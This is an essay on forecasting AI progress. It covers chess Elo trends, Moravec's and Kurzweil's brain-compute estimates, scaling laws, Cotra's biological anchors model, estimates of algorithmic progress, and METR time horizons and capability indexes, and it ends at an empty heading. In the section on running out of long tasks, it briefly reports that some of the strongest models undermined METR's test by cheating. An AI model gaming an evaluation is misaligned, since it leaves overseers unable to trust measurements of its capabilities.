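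Extra thinking time can also raise a score, though by less when the score is already high. When Claude Opus 5 moved from its "high" to its "max" setting, its score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 88.3% to 90.4%, while its score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 97.5%.

A FLOP has none of these problems. One multiplication counts the same in 2026 as it did in 2012, nobody replaces the unit when computers get good at it, and there is no maximum. Chips do perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits, so a careful comparison has to state how many digits the numbers have. But that is a far smaller complication than a change in the questions, the rules and the permitted tools. The scale used to measure hardware may therefore be part of the reason that hardware forecasts have done better.

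### Chess ratings

Chess makes it possible to check this, because it has an open-ended scale that has stayed in use for decades. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results against other rated players. *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* gives the formula for the expected share of points, W, of a player whose rating is higher by RD:

W = 1 / (10^(−RD/400) + 1)

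The Elo formula for expected score is the logistic curve again, with the rating difference in place of time. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an Elo rating is already a log-odds measure. A player who beats everyone in one group can go on to face stronger opponents, so the scale has no maximum, unlike a score on a fixed list of questions.

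On this scale, computers improved steadily. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* describes the ratings of the strongest programs from 1963 to 2011 as "strikingly linear". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress and came partly from a change to faster test computers.

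In chess, a rough forecast made in 2006 by extending the past trend would have worked well. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete program at about 800 points in 1957 and the best program of 2006 at 2902, just above the highest human rating. The average gain was 43 points a year. Extending that rate to 2020 gives a rating of about 3500, and the best program in July 2020 had 3558. The forecast would have been a little over a year behind after fourteen years, and programs kept improving at about the same pace after passing every human player.

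People used such trends to make predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil recalled in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that he had worked out how many moves ahead a champion has to look, projected the speed of specialised chess computers, and concluded that a machine would take the title in 1998. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. According to Thompson and colleagues, Deep Blue's builders planned their hardware assuming that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 points. Thompson and colleagues estimate 242 points, based on six decades of programs.

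Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows chess computers rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. Simon predicted that a computer would win the title within ten years, which would have required about 190 points a year, roughly four times the actual pace. Nobody could have known that pace in 1957, and a trend fitted in the mid-1960s would also have given the wrong date. A program called MacHack had a rating of around 1,500 by then, and a line from 800 through that point reaches 2,700 in the early 1980s, about fifteen years too soon. Those early ratings are rough, and ten years of data were not enough to average out the errors.

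Even a good rating trend is not enough to predict the date of a particular event. Deep Blue won nine years before any program on the Swedish list was rated higher than the best human. Some of that delay is because Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer, while the programs on the list ran on ordinary computers. A weaker player can also win a short match. A program rated 100 points below the champion would still score 36% of the available match points on average.

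Progress was not perfectly smooth either. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) notes that the leading program, Stockfish, improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The rating scale may also have a practical limit. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses the argument that no player will get much above 4,000 points, because a machine that almost never loses has little left to gain. If ratings rose 43 points a year from 2020, programs would reach 4,000 around 2030, more than seventy years after the first one played a complete game.

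## From computing power to ability

Deep Blue's builders could turn a hardware forecast into a chess forecast because they had an exchange rate between computing speed and rating points. For most abilities nobody had one. A hardware forecast gives the number of operations that a dollar will buy in some future year. The date of an ability also depends on how many operations the task takes, how much someone will spend on it and how efficiently programs use the hardware. If the computation available for AI grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

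years = log(operations needed ÷ operations available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Early forecasters had almost no data on how many operations the abilities they were forecasting would require. Some based their estimates on the human brain, the only system known to have those abilities.

### The brain as a yardstick

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).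 He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed before 2030.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2023.

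The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, and Moravec's own estimate had risen by a factor of 100. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. As an independent check, he used Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that the world champion could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

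Kurzweil argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. That depends on how fast price-performance improves. An error of a factor of 200 shifts his dates by less than eight years if price-performance doubles every year, but by 13 years if it doubles every 1.7 years, as it has recently.

### Hardware dates and ability dates

According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives the number of operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ of them per second. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, $1,000 would have bought Moravec's 10¹⁴ by the spring of 2026. These figures are for data-centre chips at peak speed and exclude the rest of the computer. Using 32-bit numbers would move the date to early 2028, while allowing for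 inflation since 1998 would bring it forward by a year or two. By any of these measures, the forecast he made almost thirty years earlier was right.

It helped that Moravec's forecast left room for growth to slow. In the late 1990s, he thought computers were doubling in power every year. Robotics researchers then had machines of about 500 MIPS, and reaching 100 million MIPS by 2030 required a doubling only every 1.8 years.

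At the end of 2025, a $1,000 computer was still about 230 times slower than Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, a $1,000 computer will reach his figure around 2039, 16 years late on a 22-year forecast. He had fitted a curve on which growth speeds up, from 1.8-fold a year in 2000 to 2.1-fold in 2023, and left no margin for slower growth. Between his figure for 2000 and Epoch AI's for 2025, growth averaged about 1.5-fold a year. Price-performance kept improving exponentially, but the acceleration he had found in a century of data did not continue. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. The fastest machine passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2013, about three years late.

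The predicted dates for abilities were less accurate. In 1999 Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized mobile robots, with lizard-like minds running at 5,000 MIPS, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Ordinary personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but nobody sold a robot that could do all these chores, and in 2023 Levermore judged that robots still could not fold laundry as well as shop staff. Moravec also predicted robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

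Kurzweil's main ability forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it by text will be unable to tell it from a person. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of his bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Barnett (2020) put the same question to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they have given it an 85% chance. Kurzweil also expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, roughly when language models began to do so.

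Moravec was right about the hardware but too early about household robots. Kurzweil was far too early about the hardware but may turn out to be right about conversation. If abilities arrived when hardware matched the brain, a forecaster who was wrong about the date of one should also have been wrong about the other. One reason this did not happen is that Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, but companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

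Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to develop the software by scanning brains and copying their design, but the language models that may win his bet learned mostly from text. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, he argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially but never converted that growth into years, so his argument gave no reason to expect the software to be ready when the hardware was. His best-known date, 2045 for a "singularity" in which machine intelligence transforms human life, has a similar gap. It is roughly when he expected each year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and AI Impacts finds no clear reason for choosing a billion.

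### Moravec's paradox

Most people find arithmetic laborious and crossing a cluttered room effortless, while the reverse is true for computers. Moravec attributed this difference, known as *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution, which made humans good at tasks that have long mattered for survival, such as seeing and moving, and weak at tasks far removed from them, such as long division. He estimated that a person does general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS (million instructions per second), although he put the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS.

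A single estimate of the brain's computing power is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power most tasks need. By Moravec's figures, a machine needs less than one instruction a second to match a person at arithmetic, a thirtieth of the brain's computing power to match the world champion at chess, and perhaps all of it to match a person at everything. People who judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves will mispredict both the order in which machines master tasks and the dates when they do.

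Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2050. As he predicted, computers have become good at mathematics well before housework, though the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected the opposite order. Social interaction fits his map less well, since fluent chatbots arrived before robots with skilful hands.

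Moravec also attributed the failure of early predictions about AI to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. As funding shrank, laboratories used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent programmers their largest machines for the publicity. If Moravec is right, the ratings of chess programs rose so steadily partly because the programs ran on faster hardware as it became available.

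### Scaling laws

Around 2020, researchers began to base their forecasts on measurements of AI systems instead of on the brain. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its *loss* is the average of −log(p) across tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the log score used for human forecasters, but with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

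A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives the loss from a model's size, data and training computation. In its simplest form,

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training computation, and A and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because text is not perfectly predictable. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss above E by about 11%. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, loss minus E falls in a straight line as training computation grows, just as cost does under Wright's law as cumulative output grows.

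In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. (In November 2026 it published a longer record of its models' losses.) A factor of 10,000 is about thirteen doublings, which would take 26 years under Moore's law. But OpenAI was predicting the result of a training run it had already planned. The formula gives the loss for a certain amount of computation, so an outside forecaster would still have to predict when anyone would pay for that much computation.

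Scaling laws can also mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more computation should use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and data should grow equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to not counting some of their parameters. The two ways of dividing computation are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan tested, but their efficiency diverges at larger scales.

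### Why loss does not fix a test score

A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear on tasks where small models score close to zero and larger ones suddenly do well. A forecaster cannot tell from the small models' scores when the rise will come.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, earns a point only if every digit is right, and makes its errors independently:

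| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's score rises steadily in the left column, but in the right column it stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several sharp jumps became smooth. This helps forecasters who can measure the smooth quantity. The jump is still real, because an account number with one wrong digit is useless to a customer even if the other nine are correct.

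In a later paper, Schaeffer and colleagues described another problem with multiple-choice tests. The answer a model selects depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen, but it now selects the wrong one. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes on every question.

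Recent tests suggest that predicting task scores works only some of the time. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing results and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Forecasts have done better in narrower tests. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions of task performance from training computation and the amount of text supplied with each question. The formula held over three orders of magnitude in computation, but the models were all versions of Meta's Llama 2. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network, because performance on some tasks improves with scale while performance on others levels off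 or gets worse. The network predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws.

Even an error of 3.56 points in the predicted score is small. On a logistic curve that rises 13 points a year at its midpoint, it shifts the predicted date of reaching 50% by about three months and the date of reaching 90% by about nine months. The larger difficulty is that this method needs earlier scores on the same task, which forecasters do not have for a new ability.

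### The biological anchors model

The most detailed attempt to forecast AI abilities from computing power is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model. It estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a *transformative* AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its four main inputs are the computation that training would require with 2020 methods, the price of computation, the amount developers will spend, and algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Effective compute* is the computation used multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

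Cotra estimated the required computation by combining several "anchors". For some, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and varied the length of its training tasks from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. She weighted these guesses by plausibility, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's model with later data, using John Crox's 2025 review of a similar model by Tom Davidson. Cotra's forecasts of price and spending growth were close, unlike those of the superforecasters in the XPT, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed progress of 30% a year. Even near the fast end of the range she considered, required computation would halve every two years, which is equivalent to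 progress of 41% a year. Epoch AI estimated that progress was threefold a year.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's model | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used (price, spending and length of training) | about 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.4-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.6 in the table is 3.6 divided by 1.4. Part of the gap in computation arose because Cotra did not allow for longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 70% of the total error in the growth of effective compute.

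The mistake about growth has a large effect on forecast dates. Suppose training a transformative system takes a million times as much effective compute as developers have now. At 3.6-fold yearly growth, they would reach that level in 10.8 years. At 10.7-fold growth, they would reach it in 5.8 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress would give 6.8 years. If training takes a trillion times as much compute, the waits at 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth are 21.6 and 11.7 years, so the same mistake shifts the date by about ten years instead of five.

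A mistake in the anchors matters less. If the estimate of required computation is ten times too high, the forecast date moves by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by one year at the faster rate, regardless of the gap between available and required computation. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changed the result. Most of the early argument was about the anchors, which were the strangest-looking part of the model but had some of the least effect on its forecast.

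Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and found that the latest needed 44 times less computation to match the 2012 program AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that nobody had built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, but keeping the study's rate, a 1.7-fold improvement each year, would have removed only about a quarter of the error on a logarithmic scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, and efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

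These comparisons test only the forecast's inputs. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2050s about twenty years too late by the standard of current opinion, which ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Davidson's model originally gave 2043, and Crox's version with newer inputs gives 2030. The 2030 date is also a forecast, and it still depends on the anchors, which no one can check until the kind of system being forecast exists.

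### How the critics fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent the new approaches he expected researchers to discover. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find something better first. Astral Codex Ten credits him with correctly concluding that the dates were too late, but finds that progress came from scaling existing methods rather than from a new paradigm.

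That verdict depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 analysis in which these models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Yudkowsky could fairly count this as partial support, although reasoning models are still Transformers trained with a lot of computation.

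The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing, it will eventually pass any threshold. Moore's law mattered less than he thought, since much of the growth in computation came from spending. The input that failed was the forecast of algorithmic progress. He had complained, almost in passing, that it rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

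Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to identifying the problem with Cotra's model. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that the model used single values for rates that were uncertain and could change, which made its range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Farmer and Lafond's method for forecasting hardware avoids this mistake because uncertainty about the drift widens its range with each year ahead.

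### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The input that Cotra got wrong is still the least certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, collects estimates of it for language models. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64. A 2025 study put the yearly factor at 6 by its main method and 20 by another. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the initial phase of text prediction, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

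Here is how long a gap of six orders of magnitude takes to close across that range, if computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.2-fold | 7.0 |
| 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 5.8 |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 3.9 |
| 50-fold | 180-fold | 2.7 |

By comparison, the 90% range for growth in price-performance is 1.36- to 1.66-fold a year, so the hardware part of the calculation is much better known than the rest.

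*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree more closely, at roughly three- to fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Other estimates are higher. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli guesses 6.3-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold from growth in computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

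The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing ability falls. A developer can catch up through *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training computation. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is little help in predicting how soon anyone will build the first system with a new ability, which is what Cotra wanted to know.

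The data are also sparse. One common method is to choose a level of performance and plot, over time, the least computation that any model has used to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. Taken literally, that is fivefold progress in a month, or 240-million-fold in a year. Statistical models that use more data avoid such absurd results, but some assume that all companies have equally good methods at the same time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates.

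#### Does it depend on scale?

Researchers also dispute whether algorithmic progress is a separate input at all. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

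Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach one target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the move from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's.

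Gains from an old invention can therefore look like continuing progress. In figures that Epoch AI takes from these experiments, the Transformer's advantage rises from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as computation rises 30-fold. If that relationship holds and developers use four times as much computation each year, the measured advantage grows about 1.8-fold a year even without new inventions.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates from the results by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out reasoning training and most improvements in data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. He notes that AI improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from scale. However, Epoch AI's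 *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test.

Whether algorithms improve independently of scale matters most if spending slows. If developers stopped raising their budgets, computation would grow only 1.4-fold a year as chips got cheaper. If algorithms still improved threefold a year on their own, a gap of six orders of magnitude would close in under ten years. If all algorithmic progress came from scale, at the rate in the Transformer example, closing the gap would take about 29 years.

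## How AI progress is extrapolated now

Progress in chess programs was fairly easy to extrapolate because their ratings had no maximum and meant much the same thing from one decade to the next. Since 2025, forecasters have tried to build similar measures for AI in general. The three main ones are the length of the tasks a system can complete, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the loss of the underlying language model. Each avoids some of the problems of a single benchmark score, but the pace of progress on each has changed sharply since 2024.

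### Measuring tasks in human time

METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025. The method first expresses a task's difficulty in hours. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or computer security to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

An AI model then tries every task several times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate, with the logarithm of task length where a benchmark forecast would have the date. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

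p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of success. METR fits h and β separately for each model. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h and β together give the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours.

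Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that in March 2025 this line fitted much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. A curve that eventually levels off would be hard to fit, because there was no sign of a slowdown and tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

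A scale measured in hours avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, because it has no maximum and METR can add longer tasks without starting a new series. But nearly all the tasks involve programming, machine learning or security, and a computer can mark them automatically. METR found that models do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude.

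GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon is easy to misread as meaning that a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

### How the 2025 trend fared

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.6-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Extending the trend from there gives 12 hours in January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, when the trend implied 3.4 hours. The extrapolation looked less than two years ahead and was about a year too late.

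Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and even half of 12 hours would have been well above the trend.

Restarting the extrapolation from newer models did not make it much more accurate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of under 20 hours at the end of 2026. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

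The pace had increased, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks faster on the expanded set, mainly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks therefore affects the measured speed of progress, but on both sets, growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average.

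The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, a doubling about every three and a half months, and notes that METR had seen hints of this in 2025. A forecaster at that time could extrapolate from six years of data or from about one year of faster growth. The longer record gave the worse forecast, although longer records had given better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests on other technologies, because each technology's average rate of improvement was fairly constant.

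The faster pace may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. Once this stage was as large as earlier training, growth would return to its old rate, and the speed-up would have moved the trend forward by less than a year.

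Opus 4.6 was about a year ahead of the old trend in February 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. If it was exactly 16 hours, Mythos Preview was also about a year ahead, which would fit a return to the old pace. If it was longer, the lead may have kept growing.

### Running out of long tasks

METR could give only a lower bound because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert adds that some of the strongest models undermined the test by cheating.

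The human times are also least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would make the best models' horizons look too long.

The choice of curve matters more when there are few long tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the whole curve shallower and move its 50% point toward longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out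 the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a handful of research tasks on which it did well.

As with hardware, these errors are less serious when converted into time, because a factor of two in the time horizon is only three to seven months of progress. But the conversion works only while METR can measure the horizon. To measure a 100-hour horizon, METR needs tasks that take people longer than 100 hours, and it must pay people to do them or rely on estimates of how long they would take.

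METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's tasks can measure greater abilities than ordinary benchmarks can, but they still have an upper limit.

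### Capability indexes

Another way to get past the ceiling of a single benchmark is to link many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with a method that Anson Ho and colleagues described in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. The basic formula comes from school and university testing, where it is called *item response theory*:

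expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for every test. Model A scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. These scores are +2 and −2 in log-odds, so the hard test is four units more difficult. Model B scores 50% on the hard test, which makes it two units more able than A. A later model, C, has no score on the easy test because all new models pass it, but it scores 88% on the hard one. That places C two units above B and four above A, even though there may never have been a single test that was useful for comparing A and C. As long as some models have scores on both a new benchmark and an older one, the series can continue after the older one saturates.

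An index also reduces the effect of a few faulty questions or an unusual rule in any one test, but its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and nobody can tell from a forecast of 170 alone what a system will be able to do. A forecaster can convert the number into an expected score on a benchmark of known difficulty, but a benchmark's difficulty cannot be measured while every model scores zero on it.

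*General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. It also notes that people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. If the ECI and the time horizon both speed up, the tests they share might be responsible, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

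Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up with hindcasts. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

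A single straight line worked best on the fourth measure, an index built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which is unlike the work companies have trained them for. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other fields. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in pace.

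The two-line result is more useful for explaining what happened than for predicting the next change. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to, so would have had to use the slower line. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so its tests do not settle how fast progress is now.

A trend for the whole industry can also hide different trends at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the doubling of the ECI's slope in 2024 reflected a change at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If each company got a single boost from reinforcement learning at a different time, the second doubling is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A forecaster who treated the two doublings as successive accelerations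 would expect growth four times as fast as before 2024, which neither company's record shows.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

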